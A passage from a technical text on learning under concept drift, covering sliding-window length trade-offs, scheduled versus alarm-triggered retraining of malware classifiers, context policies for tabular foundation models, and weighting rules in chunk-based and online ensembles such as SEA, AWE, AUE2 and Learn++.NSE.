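| Method | Cost | Labels needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining | The same every period, even when nothing has changed | A fresh batch every period | Accuracy sags before each update and jumps after it |
| Retraining on an alarm | Training only after alarms, plus the detector | A new training set after each alarm, and a steady supply if the detector tracks errors | Accuracy falls without an alarm, or retraining after an alarm brings no gain |
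| Sliding window | Training on w examples per update | A steady supply | Slow recovery after a change (w too long), or worse accuracy than a longer window in quiet periods (w too short) |
| Reset | Little training, but a weak model at first | Many new labels soon after the alarm | Accuracy drops at the alarm and climbs back slowly |
| All data so far | Grows with every update | All labels ever collected | A model trained on recent data alone does better on new examples |
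| Replay | Slightly more than training on new data alone | New labels plus the stored sample | Rare or old classes disappear from the predictions |

In the threshold example, suppose a sliding window holds 1,000 examples when θ suddenly drops from 10 to 7. While most of the window predates the drift, most of its examples in the band between the two lines are positive, so a threshold of 10 still gives the fewest training errors. The learned threshold jumps to 7 when the new examples outnumber the old ones, after about 500. Until then accuracy stays at 74.5%, even if the operator retrains after every example. A model trained on all data would need as many new examples as it has old ones, so after 10,000 stable examples it would need another 10,000.

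A reset avoids this wait. After 1,000 stable examples, DDM needed 80 more to detect the same drift, and a learner restricted to thresholds on x1 + x2 averages below 1% error with 100 examples of the new concept. DDM's warning level also helps, because the operator can start collecting examples for the new model before the alarm.

Retraining on all data collected so far also takes more computation. An operator who does this once a year for 12 years processes 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78 yearly batches, compared with 12 for one who trains on each year's data only once.

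### The best window length

A longer window gives the learner more examples, but older ones. The model's extra error, compared with the best model of its kind for the current concept, is roughly

error ≈ √(d/w) + wΔ

The first term is estimation error, which comes from having only w examples. The model's flexibility is measured by d, which in theory is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that models of this kind can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier it equals the number of inputs plus one, so d = 10 means nine inputs. The second term is staleness. Δ is the drift per example, measured as the total variation distance between one concept and the next, which is the largest difference in probability that the two assign to any event. In the threshold example it is the share of inputs whose label changes. If θ slides from 10 to 7 over 25,500 examples, 25.5% of the square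 changes label and Δ is about 0.00001.

The error is smallest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

½ √d / w^(3/2) = Δ, so w = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3)

For d = 10, this gives:

| Drift per example, Δ | Best window | Estimation error | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | about 2,900 | 5.8% | 2.9% | 8.8% |
| 0.0001 | about 630 | 12.6% | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 0.001 | about 136 | 27.2% | 13.6% | 40.7% |

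At the best window length, staleness is always half the estimation error. Doubling that length raises their sum by only 14%, and halving it raises the sum by 11%. Large mistakes do more harm when the window is too long. A window ten times too long multiplies the sum by 3.5, while one ten times too short multiplies it by 2.1.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give the same two terms up to constant factors and a best window of order (d/Δ²)^(1/3). The resulting error is of order (dΔ)^(1/3), and earlier work had shown that no method can improve on that order. The 4 in the formula above comes from setting both constants to 1, which the theory does not justify. If staleness is instead taken as wΔ/2, because the average example in the window is only half as old as the oldest, the 4 disappears and the window is 1.6 times longer. The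 formula therefore gives an order of magnitude, which the operator can refine by testing a few window lengths on past data.

Several things are missing from it:

- **Sudden drift.** The formula assumes steady change. After a switch, every example from before it is misleading, and in a long stable period no example is too old.
- **Late labels.** If labels arrive D examples late, staleness becomes (w + D)Δ. The best window stays the same, but the error grows by DΔ, and no window length removes it. With Δ = 0.001 and a delay of 100 examples, that is ten points.
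- **Few labels.** If the operator labels one example in ten, a window of w labels spans 10w examples, which has the same effect as drift ten times faster. At Δ = 0.00001, the best window falls from 2,900 labels to 630, spread over 6,300 examples.
- **Returning concepts.** A window treats an example from last winter as stale even if winter has just come back.

The total variation distance can also exaggerate the drift, because it counts changes that make no difference to the model. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) replaces it with a measure called discrepancy, which counts only changes that affect the losses of the models under consideration.

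The largest obstacle in practice is that nobody knows Δ, the limit on the drift. Mazzetto and Upfal call it unrealistic to assume a known limit, and their algorithm doesn't need one. It starts with the latest example and keeps doubling the window. Before each doubling, it compares the latest r examples with the latest 2r and finds the model whose error rate differs most between the two sets. If that difference is within four times the expected estimation error, the algorithm accepts the longer window. Otherwise it stops at r. They prove that the result is within a constant factor of what the best window would guarantee. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies a similar search to estimating the frequencies of categories.

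The constant factor matters with small samples. The two error rates can differ by at most one half, because the longer window contains the shorter one. With d = 10 and an estimation error of √(10/r) with no further constants, four times that error stays above one half until r reaches 640. The algorithm would therefore never choose a window shorter than 1,024 examples when that many are available, even if every label had flipped 200 examples earlier. Resetting the model when an alarm is raised reacts much faster to such a change.

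Resetting after a false alarm discards data that is still valid. With d = 10, replacing 10,000 stored examples with the first 100 new ones raises the estimation term from 3% to 32%. It is safer to train the new model alongside the old one and switch only when the new one does better on recent labels.

### Retraining on a schedule or on an alarm

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared a fixed classifier, scheduled retraining and retraining on an alarm. They used the five largest families in a collection of Android malware, 23,190 apps dated from 2005 to 2020. Each experiment trained a classifier to distinguish one family, whose apps arrived in date order, from a second family that served as a fixed comparison. The test included no harmless software, so the task was to sort malware into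 families rather than to detect it.

They split the first family into batches of 50 apps, with 30 for training and the next 20 for testing, and added the same 30 and 20 apps from the comparison family to every batch. The fixed classifier trained on the first batch only. Under scheduled retraining, every batch had its own model, trained on that batch's 30 older apps. Under retraining on an alarm, a new model replaced the old one only when a detector signalled a change in the apps. The detectors used no labels. One, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around the apps of a reference batch and raises an alarm when the ratio of apps outside it to apps inside it changes by more than a set amount. Another groups the apps of neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how well separated the clusters are. The third, maximum mean discrepancy, is a statistical test of whether two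 batches come from the same distribution.

The table gives the results for a small neural network, averaged over the 20 pairs of families.

| Updating method | Accuracy | Share of retraining saved |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed classifier | 82.5% | 100% |
| Alarm from maximum mean discrepancy | 93.8% | over 69% |
| Alarm from clustering | 94.8% | about 58% |
| Alarm from one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | over 65% |
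| Scheduled retraining, every batch | 96.7% | 0% |

Retraining when the one-class support vector machine raised an alarm achieved 87% of scheduled retraining's gain over the fixed classifier, with about a third of the training. The updating method also mattered more than the type of classifier. The best of the four types averaged 84.2% when fixed, and the worst averaged 93.3% with scheduled retraining.

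These accuracies are higher than a real deployment would reach. For each model, the researchers tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that scored best on the test apps themselves, because the batches were too small to spare any for validation. They warn that this procedure is unrealistic and that the results are an upper bound. They argue that the comparison between methods remains fair because they tuned all the models in a similar way, but the tuning favored the retrained models. Under scheduled retraining, each model's settings were fitted to the same batch used to measure its accuracy, whereas the fixed classifier's settings were fitted only to the first batch, so it gained almost nothing on later ones. Part of the gap between 82.5% and 96.7% therefore comes from chance fits to the test data that helped only the retrained models. The researchers also chose each detector's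 alarm level after seeing the trade-off between accuracy and amount of training on the same data, which makes the savings in training look better than they are.

The comparison counted trained models but not labels. In practice, the larger saving may be in labels, because a detector that works without them lets the operator label apps only after an alarm. Like any label-free monitor, though, it misses changes that affect only the labels.

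### Keeping old data

Haque and colleagues also used the LAMDA malware data to test a classifier that gets updates. They trained a neural network year by year in three ways: continuing training on each new year's apps alone, retraining from scratch on all years so far, and using replay with a stored sample of 200 apps. After each year's training, they averaged F1 over all the years in the collection, past and future.

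| After training up to | New year only | All data so far | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 48.9% | 46.9% | 46.6% |
| 2018 | 76.6% | 76.6% | 75.9% |
| 2019 | 79.7% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| 2022 | 75.9% | 85.0% | 77.0% |
| 2024 | 82.5% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| 2025 | 72.7% | 88.5% | 80.6% |

In 2013 all three methods had seen the same data, so the two-point gap in the first row is noise, and gaps of that size elsewhere mean little. Old data brought no benefit beyond this noise until 2019. The advantage then grew to 9 points in 2022 and nearly 16 in 2025. The last increase came about because the training set for 2025 had only about 18 malicious apps, and a model that trains on almost nothing but harmless apps gets worse at recognising malware. A sample of 200 older apps prevented about half of that loss.

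The measure gives old years the same weight as new ones, which favours methods with a long memory. The operator of a virus scanner cares mostly about next year's apps, so the table overstates the benefit of old data for that use.

Old data mattered far more when the network classified malware into 154 families. After 2024, the model trained on all data reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 13.3% for training on the new year only and 12.5% for replay. A replay sample of 200 apps contains only one or two per family, too few for the model to retain what it learned about each family. The right size for a replay sample therefore depends on the number of classes.

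Haque and colleagues also tested CADE, a published method for adapting malware classifiers to drift. On an older Android collection ending in 2018, it reached an F1 of 89%. On LAMDA it reached 44%, missed 47% of the malware and flagged 17% of the harmless apps. Classifiers that were never updated had an F1 at least as high on the years from 2018 on, with far fewer false alarms. The two tests don't cover identical periods, but there is no sign that the adaptation helped on LAMDA, the longer and harder collection.

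### Windows for pretrained models

Tabular foundation models make a sliding window much simpler to use. These are large neural networks trained once, mostly on artificial tables. To classify a new row, the model takes a set of labelled rows, called the context, and predicts the new row's label without changing any parameters. Updating the model therefore only requires changing which rows are in the context. The simplest policy, first in, first out (FIFO), drops the oldest rows as new ones arrive.

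Two recent methods use more elaborate policies for a context of 1,000 rows. DualFIFO, from *In-Context Learning of Evolving Data Streams with Tabular Foundational Models* (Lourenço, Gama and colleagues, 2025), keeps the latest 750 rows plus 250 older ones balanced across the classes. With the network TabPFN, it averaged 82.8% on seven real streams, against 78.9% for the best of several tuned ensembles of decision trees. CURE, from *Bounded Context Management for Tabular Foundation Models on Stream Learning* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), also keeps 250 older rows, but a row that leaves the recent part stays only if the network was uncertain about it when it arrived. When the older part is full, CURE deletes one of the two most similar rows in its largest class. CURE beat the best classical method on all seven of its streams, by 0.5 to 19.6 points. It also beat DualFIFO in 17 of 18 comparisons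 on the same networks, though by only 0.4 points on average.

In *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models on Data Streams* (October 2026), Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues tested whether the older rows contribute anything. They ran 16 methods on nine streams with test-then-train evaluation and limited every method that stores rows to 1,000. With the network TabICL, plain FIFO averaged 86.0% and CURE 85.7%. With TabPFN, FIFO averaged 80.5% and DualFIFO 80.4%. FIFO and the elaborate policy never differed by more than 0.6 points on two of the streams at limits of 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 rows.

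DualFIFO's result follows almost directly from its rule, which deletes the oldest row of the most common class. When the classes are equally common, the 250 "older" rows are roughly those that have just left the recent part, so the context is nearly the same as FIFO's. Neither policy stores whole contexts from past concepts, so the test does not evaluate that approach.

Memory size mattered more than policy. Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 rows increased TabICL's accuracy from 78.8% to 81.8% on a stream of weather records. On an artificial stream with sudden drifts, accuracy peaked at 500 rows, which is consistent with the trade-off between estimation error and staleness. The choice of network made the largest difference. The best network, Google's TabFM, averaged 86.9% with FIFO. The table compares it with TabICL and with the best of three ensembles of decision trees on each stream.

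| Stream | Drift | TabFM | TabICL | Best tree ensemble | No-change predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price, up or down | unknown | 95.0% | 94.4% | 90.0% | 85.3% |
| Rain or no rain | unknown | 82.0% | 81.8% | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Household, from its smart meter | unknown | 92.6% | 90.6% | 71.7% | 1.1% |
| Building in a webcam image | unknown | 92.4% | 91.7% | 80.2% | 0% |
| Activity, from worn sensors | unknown | 63.5% | 62.9% | 61.9% | 20.3% |
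| Artificial loan data | sudden | 94.2% | 93.5% | 91.4% | 64.7% |
| Artificial threshold data | gradual | 89.4% | 89.1% | 89.0% | 56.1% |
| Artificial moving clusters | incremental | 93.8% | 93.2% | 88.8% | 26.0% |
| Artificial decision trees | recurring | 78.9% | 76.7% | 74.3% | 50.5% |

TabFM came first on every stream except the one with sudden drift, where a version of TabPFN trained on drifting tables reached 94.7%. This training raised TabPFN's average by 3.3 points, mostly on the smart-meter and recurring streams. But with only nine streams, even a method that won on all of them would get a p-value of 0.0039 in Verma and colleagues' test, just above the 0.0038 they required after correcting for 13 comparisons.

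The methods differed least under gradual drift, as one would expect when the old and new concepts alternate. Verma and colleagues write that the methods also differed very little on the incremental stream, but their accuracies on it ranged from 71% to 94%. Each kind of drift was tested on a different artificial task, so the results don't show which kind is hardest.

After the first sudden drift in the loan data, the pretrained networks recovered quickly, while two of the three tree ensembles did not regain even the lowest accuracy level the researchers tracked before the next drift. In a later stretch where consecutive labels often repeated, one tree ensemble overtook TabFM. On a separate small stream, TabFM needed 60 examples to regain 90% of its earlier accuracy with a memory of 50 rows, and 601 with 1,000 rows. The latter delay is close to the half-window delay in the threshold example.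 Choosing the best memory size for each stretch with hindsight raised TabFM's accuracy around the drift from 88.6% to 92.8%, and an automatic selector reached 90.7%. These memory-size results come from one stream and one random seed.

Late labels hurt every method. Verma and colleagues delayed the labels by 1,000 examples on four of the streams, which lowered TabFM's average from 86.9% to 75.9% and the strongest tree ensemble's from 79.2% to 69.2%. The pretrained networks lost about as much as the tree ensembles but stayed ahead because they started higher. Most of the loss came from the smart-meter stream, where TabFM fell from 92.6% to 61.3%. This was also the only stream where an elaborate policy helped, with CURE reaching 63.8%.

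The researchers also varied how often the context changed, which is equivalent to varying a retraining schedule. TabICL lost at most 0.3 points on the three streams with real data or sudden drift, and nothing on the recurring one, when the context was updated every 10 rows instead of every row. With updates every 1,000 rows, it lost 1 point on the weather records but nearly 20 on the smart-meter data. The right schedule depends on the stream, and an operator can find it by replaying past data at several intervals.

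Updating less often hardly reduced computation, because the network reprocesses the whole context at every prediction. TabFM took 167 milliseconds per prediction on a graphics processor and TabICL 58, whereas the three tree ensembles took 3 to 8 on an ordinary processor. At cloud prices of September 2026, a million predictions cost about $26 with TabFM, $9 with TabICL and less than $1 with any of the tree ensembles. Classifying ten rows at a time cut TabICL's time on the smart-meter stream from 88 to 13 milliseconds per row and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Small experimental networks that store the processed context kept computation nearly constant as memory grew, but nobody has shown this for the large ones. TabFM's licence also rules out commercial use, so the practical choice for a company among these networks is TabICL with the latest few hundred to 1,000 rows.

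## Chunk-based ensembles: one model per batch, weighted by recent accuracy

A sliding window keeps recent examples, so nothing remains of a concept once its examples have left the window. A chunk-based ensemble keeps models instead. It trains a separate model on each chunk, deletes the data, and lets the stored models vote on later predictions. Adapting to drift then mostly means changing how much each vote counts. The methods in this family share one loop:

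1. The members vote on each example of the new chunk.
2. The true labels arrive, and the algorithm measures every member's errors on the chunk.
3. It trains a new model on the same chunk.
4. It sets the voting weights from the measured errors and may delete some members.

In *Mining Concept-Drifting Data Streams using Ensemble Classifiers*, Wang, Fan and colleagues state the assumption behind step 2, that the newest labelled chunk resembles the coming data more closely than any earlier chunk does. The loop needs no drift detector, because a member that no longer fits the data makes more errors and loses weight.

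### What each method does with its old models

The simplest version is the Streaming Ensemble Algorithm (SEA) of Street and Kim. Every member has one vote, and the ensemble has a fixed size, usually 25 models. SEA holds each new model back for one chunk to test it on examples outside its training set. If the ensemble is full, the new model replaces a member with a lower quality score.

With two classes, SEA adds 1 − m points to a member's score for each correct prediction on the chunk and subtracts 1 − m for each wrong one, where m is the difference between the two classes' shares of the ensemble's vote. After a vote of 13 to 12, m is 0.04 and the member gains or loses 0.96. After a vote of 24 to 1, it gains or loses 0.08. SEA therefore favours members that are right on examples where the vote is close.

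An old model in SEA keeps its full vote until a better one replaces it. After a sudden drift, SEA adds at most one model of the new concept per chunk, so an ensemble of 25 old models does not change its predictions until new models have replaced 13 of them. Each new model waits one chunk before joining, so this takes at least 14 chunks, or 3,500 examples at 250 per chunk. If the drift brings back an earlier concept, one surviving model of that concept shortens the wait by one chunk.

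The Accuracy Weighted Ensemble (AWE) of Wang and colleagues gives accurate members more votes. It measures errors by the probability f_i(x) that member i assigns to the correct label of example x. On a chunk of n examples, the member's mean squared error is

MSE_i = (1/n) Σ (1 − f_i(x))²

AWE compares this with the error of a model that guesses in proportion to the class frequencies p(c):

MSE_r = Σ p(c) (1 − p(c))²

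The member's weight is the difference:

w_i = MSE_r − MSE_i

AWE discards members whose weight is zero or negative and keeps the best K of the rest. It scores the newest model by cross-validation, training on part of the chunk and testing on the remainder, because testing a model on its own training data overestimates its accuracy.

AWE can discard a member that is more accurate than chance. With two equally common classes, MSE_r is 0.25. A member that always gives its chosen label a probability of 1 has an MSE equal to its error rate, so AWE discards it once that rate reaches 25%, even though random guessing would have a 50% error rate. If a member with a 25% error rate instead gives its chosen labels a probability of 0.75, its MSE is 0.1875 and it stays. The rule therefore suits models with well-calibrated probabilities.

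Wang and colleagues also prove that an ensemble of k models, one per chunk, has a smaller expected error than one model trained on all k chunks if each model's weight is inversely proportional to its expected error. They treat the output of model i as the true probability plus a random error with variance σ_i². If these errors are independent, the weighted ensemble has variance 1/Σ(1/σ_i²), and they assume the single model's variance is at least Σσ_i²/k². For two chunks with variances of 1 and 4, the ensemble's variance is 0.8 and the single model's is at least 1.25.

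This proof assumes that the models' errors are independent, which drift can make false. In the threshold example, every model trained at θ = 10 errs on the same band after θ falls to 7, so averaging ten of them leaves the same errors as using one. Wang and colleagues caution that the result does not show that the ensemble beats a single model trained on fewer, more recent chunks.

If AWE still has a model of a returning concept, that model regains its influence after one chunk, because the weights depend only on the newest chunk. When θ moves from 7 to 10, the model learned at 7 has an error of 25.5%, just above the limit of 25%, so AWE deletes it after the first full chunk. It can return only if the implementation keeps such models in a separate store without letting them vote.

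The second version of the Accuracy Updated Ensemble, AUE2, uses the same two errors in a gentler formula:

w_i = 1 / (MSE_r + MSE_i + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. AUE2 treats the newest model as having zero error, so its weight is 1/(MSE_r + ε). Weights never reach zero, and AUE2 removes a model only when the ensemble is full and that model is the weakest. Sun and colleagues used AUE2's weights in their own method, which they compared with four earlier methods in 2017.

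AUE2 also continues to train its members on each new chunk, which requires a learner that can update an existing model, usually an incremental decision tree. This makes members more accurate while a concept lasts, because they learn from many chunks instead of one, but it also makes them lose some of what they learned about earlier concepts. If a model first trained at θ = 7 is later trained on chunks from θ = 10 and θ = 13, then when θ returns to 7, the ensemble can reuse only what the model has retained from its first training.

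*Incremental Learning of Concept Drift in Nonstationary Environments* (Elwell and Polikar, 2011) describes Learn++.NSE, an algorithm that never deletes a model. When a chunk arrives, the algorithm measures the existing ensemble's error rate E on it. It then scores each member on the same chunk, giving weight E to examples the ensemble got right and weight 1 to examples it got wrong. If E is 25%, the misclassified quarter of the chunk carries 57% of the total weight, so members that handle these unfamiliar examples well gain the most.

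Let ε_k be member k's weighted error, with the counts rescaled to sum to 1. If an old member's error exceeds one half, the algorithm sets it to one half, and if the newest model's error does, the algorithm trains a replacement. It then computes

β_k = ε_k / (1 − ε_k)

which runs from 0 for a perfect member to 1 for a useless one. Next it averages the member's present and past values of β_k, with the recent ones counting more. The weights in this average follow a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with one setting for its slope and another for its halfway point. Elwell and Polikar set these to 0.5 and 10 in all their experiments. If β̄_k is the average, the voting weight is

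W_k = ln(1/β̄_k)

A member with a steady error of 10% gets a weight of 2.20, one with 30% gets 0.85, and one with 50% gets 0. A member whose weight falls to zero stays in the ensemble, and its weight rises again when its error falls.

### A vote after an old concept returns

Suppose an ensemble holds three models from the threshold example, learned at θ = 7, 10 and 13, and θ has just returned to 7. All three give hard yes/no answers, so each MSE is an error rate. At θ = 7, 24.5% of the inputs are positive, so MSE_r is 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.185. The table shows the votes after one labelled chunk of the returned concept. It leaves out the new model that each method would train on that chunk.

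| | Error on the new chunk | SEA | AWE | AUE2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 7 | 0% | 1 | 0.185 | 5.41 |
| Model 10 | 25.5% | 1 | dropped | 2.27 |
| Model 13 | 51% | 1 | dropped | 1.44 |
| Ensemble answers like | | model 10 | model 7 | model 7 |
| Accuracy | | 74.5% | 100% | 100% |

When models differ only in their threshold, a vote always gives the same answers as one of them, the weighted median. No more than half the voting weight belongs to models with lower thresholds, and no more than half to models with higher ones. With equal votes, the weighted median is the middle model, here model 10. AWE keeps only model 7, assuming that model is still stored. Under AUE2, model 7 has more weight than the other two together, 5.41 against 3.71, so it decides the vote.

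Suppose the period at θ = 10 lasted two chunks and left two copies of model 10. Under AUE2, the stale members have 2.27 + 2.27 + 1.44 = 5.98 votes against 5.41. They win the vote on every input between the old and new lines, and accuracy falls back to 74.5%, even though the ensemble contains a perfect model and gives it the largest weight.

Long periods make this more likely, because they leave more models behind. Under AUE2's formula, n identical stale members with error e outvote one perfect model when

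n > 1 + e / MSE_r

With balanced classes, four copies of a model that is wrong half the time are enough to win the vote. The model trained on the newest chunk adds another 5.41 votes for θ = 7, so the stale models then need five copies of model 10 to win instead of two. AUE2 also keeps training the stale members, which moves them towards the new concept, but slowly if they have already learned from many old chunks.

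AWE avoids the problem only when the drift is severe enough to reduce the stale models' weights to zero. If θ moves from 10 to 9, model 10 errs on 9.5% of inputs and gets a weight of 0.146, against 0.241 for a perfect model, so two copies of model 10 outvote a perfect one. The ensemble then loses 9.5 points of accuracy instead of 25.5, but the loss lasts until the ensemble gains more models of the new concept or drops the old ones.

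Wang and colleagues saw the effect of surplus members on a year of credit card transactions. With 256 models available, using only the highest-weighted ones earned more than using all 256, except when they used just the single best model.

Learn++.NSE is slower to recall a model after a sudden return because it averages over time. A simplified version uses a plain average over the last ten chunks instead of the sigmoid and ignores the example weights. If θ was 13 for at least nine chunks before returning to 7, model 7 had errors above one half in those nine chunks, so after one good chunk its average β is 0.9 and its weight is 0.11. Model 13 has the reverse history and a weight of 2.30, while model 10 has a weight of 1.07. The weighted vote of the three stored models therefore matches model 13's prediction, with 49% accuracy. Model 7 outweighs the other two only after eight chunks, so until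 then recovery depends mostly on models trained on the new chunks.

### Choosing the chunk size

The ensemble always classifies a chunk with weights computed from earlier chunks. If θ drops from 10 to 7 at the start of a 500-example chunk, an ensemble that was perfect before the drift makes about 128 errors on that chunk. No weighting rule can prevent this, because the evidence for changing the weights is in that chunk's labels, which arrive after the ensemble has classified it.

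A drift inside a chunk can cause more errors. Suppose the first 60% of a chunk follows θ = 10 and the last 40% follows θ = 7. Model 10 has an error of 10.2% on this chunk and model 7 has 15.3%, so the old model still gets more weight. A new threshold model trained on the chunk also learns θ = 10, just as a model trained on a sliding window does while most of the examples in the window are old. The ensemble then also applies the old concept to the whole next chunk.

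If the ensemble follows whichever concept fills more than half of the latest chunk, the delay ranges from half a chunk to one and a half chunks, and averages one chunk if the drift is equally likely to occur at any point. The move from 10 to 7 then causes an average of 64 extra errors with chunks of 250 and 510 with chunks of 2,000. With one such drift every 10,000 examples, the delay lowers average accuracy by about 5 points for the larger chunks and by less than 1 point for the smaller ones.

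Small chunks give each model few examples to learn from and make the error rates that determine the weights noisy. An error rate of 25% measured on 30 examples has a standard error of 8 percentage points, compared with 2.7 on 250 examples, so with very small chunks a good model can lose most of its weight by chance.

Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off on artificial streams with ten inputs, where the boundary between the classes moved continuously. The number of changing coefficients ranged from two to eight, and their speed of change varied tenfold. Random noise flipped 5% of the labels. The table gives error rates for three ways of using the data: the newest model alone, an ensemble of models from the last eight chunks, and one model trained on all eight chunks together. Naive Bayes is a classifier that treats the inputs as independent within each class.

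| Chunk size | Tree, newest chunk | Eight trees | One tree, eight chunks | Naive Bayes, newest chunk | Eight naive Bayes models | One naive Bayes model, eight chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 18.76% | 12.19% | 16.76% | 8.09% | 7.55% | 8.70% |
| 500 | 17.59% | 11.25% | 14.97% | 7.51% | 7.50% | 8.69% |
| 750 | 16.47% | 10.84% | 14.86% | 7.22% | 7.45% | 8.69% |
| 1,000 | 16.00% | 10.54% | 14.68% | 7.02% | 7.35% | 10.53% |

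The ensemble beat the single model trained on the same data in every row. The gain was large for decision trees and small for naive Bayes, which suggests that most of the trees' gain came from averaging. Small changes in the training data can change a tree considerably, and averaging several trees reduces this variation whether or not the concept drifts. Naive Bayes is more stable, so its results show the effect of old models more directly. The older models lowered the error by half a point with 250 examples per chunk but raised it by a third of a point with 1,000, since the newest model was already well trained and the others were up to eight chunks out of date.

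Splitting the same amount of data into smaller chunks also reduced the error of the tree ensembles. With 2,000 examples in total, an ensemble of two trees trained on 1,000 each had an error of 15.62%, four on 500 each had 12.91%, and eight on 250 each had 12.19%. Part of this gain may come from more up-to-date models, because an ensemble with smaller chunks adds a new tree more often.

In a separate test with ten trees and chunks of 500 to 2,000 examples, Wang and colleagues report that large chunks raised the error because the ensemble could not react to changes within a chunk. Small chunks also raised the error when the ensemble had too few members to make up for the weakness of each one. The best chunk size therefore depends on both the number of members and the speed of drift.

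The number of members can matter less than the weighting rule. *Comparative study between incremental and ensemble learning on data streams* tested SEA and AWE with 10, 20 and 30 members and chunks of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 examples. Across the nine combinations, AWE's accuracy stayed between 92.9% and 93.9%, while SEA's ranged from 83.7% with the fewest members and smallest chunks to 88.1% with the most members and largest chunks. SEA's results also varied more between runs, by up to ±3 points compared with about ±0.1 for AWE.

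Some recent designs use smaller chunks and compensate for the weaker members that result. *A Broad Ensemble Learning System for Drifting Stream Classification* (Bakhshi, Ghahramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses chunks of fewer than 50 examples. Separate networks trained on so little data would be weak and slow to maintain, so all members share one set of learned features, which the system updates with every chunk, and differ only in the final layer, which turns features into labels.

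### Learn++.NSE against SEA and simpler rules

Elwell and Polikar tested Learn++.NSE on four kinds of stream, each 50 times. The first had drifting clusters of points, with classes that appeared and disappeared. The second was a checkerboard pattern that rotated a full turn over 400 chunks, under four speed schedules. The third had 200 chunks, in which the threshold θ moved from 8 to 9, then to 7.5 and then to 9.5, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The last held 50 years of daily weather records from an air base in Nebraska, and the task was to predict rain on each of the next 30 days.

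They compared it with a model trained only on the newest chunk, with SEA, and with a variant that set each member's weight from its latest error alone. Comparing against that variant shows what averaging over time contributes. The table gives average accuracy when all the members were support vector machines, which separate the classes with the widest possible margin.

| Stream | Examples per chunk | Newest model alone | SEA | Latest error only | Learn++.NSE |
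|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting clusters | 15–20 | 74.6% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 81.0% |
| Rotating checkerboard, four schedules | 25 | 76.6–79.9% | 71.6–78.5% | 77.8–83.7% | 81.6–84.0% |
| Threshold data | 250 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Weather | 30 | 67.8% | 77.8% | 70.2% | 78.8% |

Averaging error rates over time gained 8.6 points on the weather data but only 0.2 on the threshold data. The difference arises because an error rate measured on 30 days is about three times noisier than one measured on 250 examples. Averaging delays the recall of past models when an old concept suddenly returns, but it makes the weights depend less on chance when chunks are small.

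In the weather data, it rained on 31% of the days, so always forecasting "no rain" would be 69% accurate. The model trained only on the latest 30 days was less accurate than that. Learn++.NSE beat that model by 10 points and SEA by 1 point, with an uncertainty of about 1 point on each result. Elwell and Polikar found the lead over SEA significant only at certain times.

Learn++.NSE is reported to have outperformed SEA on the drifting clusters with both support vector machines and decision trees, but the reported averages support this only for the trees (82.8% against 81.7%). With support vector machines, SEA was 0.3 points ahead, well within the uncertainty. SEA failed most clearly on the checkerboard, where equal votes for outdated models left it less accurate than the newest model alone.

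The checkerboard also provides the best evidence that Learn++.NSE can reuse old models. The pattern repeats after half a turn, which at constant speed is 200 chunks after each model's training. Elwell and Polikar recorded every member's weight and found that it was high 200 chunks after training and low at 100 and 300 chunks, when the black and white squares had swapped. Learn++.NSE was the only method in the comparison whose accuracy improved in the second half of the stream. The old concept came back gradually here, so the average had time to adjust.

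These tests are easier for the ensembles than deployment would be. On the three artificial streams, the test examples came from the same concept as the chunk that the methods had just trained on. The results therefore leave out the first chunk after each drift, which every method would have predicted with weights set before the drift. Only the weather test measured predictions for the following month.

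Keeping every model takes more computation as the stream grows. Over 583 chunks of weather data, Learn++.NSE scored its members about 170,000 times, compared with fewer than 15,000 for an ensemble capped at 25 members. With naive Bayes members, the run took 117 seconds, compared with 12 for SEA. Elwell and Polikar still advise against a cap, because their preliminary tests showed that deleting members hurt most when concepts returned. But on a stream with thousands of chunks a year, the scoring time per chunk would keep rising, and the operator would eventually have to choose which models to keep.

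## Online ensembles: updating every member on every example

A chunk-based ensemble cannot react to a drift until the labels of a whole chunk have arrived. With chunks of 500, this delay caused about 128 errors when θ dropped from 10 to 7 in the threshold example. An online ensemble uses each label as soon as it arrives, both to train its members and to adjust their votes, so it can start adapting after the first few errors.

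The operator also doesn't have to choose a chunk size. The drawback of online learning, according to *A survey on learning from imbalanced data streams* (Aguiar, Krawczyk and Cano, 2022), is that a single example may be noise or represent its concept poorly. Online ensembles therefore need a way to distinguish drift from such examples.

Members must be able to learn from one example at a time. Naive Bayes does this easily because it only keeps counts. Most online ensembles use the Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that starts as a single leaf and grows as examples arrive. Each leaf counts the input values and labels of the examples that reach it. At regular intervals, the tree scores the possible splits and divides the leaf if the best input leads the second best by more than

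ε = √(R² ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of examples in the leaf, R is the range of the score (1 for information gain with two classes), and δ is the accepted probability of a wrong choice. If δ is one in ten million, the best input needs a lead of 0.20 after 200 examples and 0.04 after 5,000. The tree never revises a split, so after a drift it keeps branches that fit the old concept. Most online ensembles therefore also delete or replace members.

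### Dynamic Weighted Majority

Kolter and Maloof (2007), in *Dynamic Weighted Majority*, start with one member of weight 1. All members train on every example, but the ensemble changes its weights and membership only on every p-th example:

1. Each member predicts the label, and the ensemble multiplies the weight of every wrong member by β, usually 0.5.
2. The weighted vote gives the ensemble's prediction.
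3. The ensemble rescales all weights so that the largest is 1.
4. It deletes members whose weight is below a threshold, usually 0.01.
5. If the ensemble's prediction was wrong, it adds an untrained member with weight 1.

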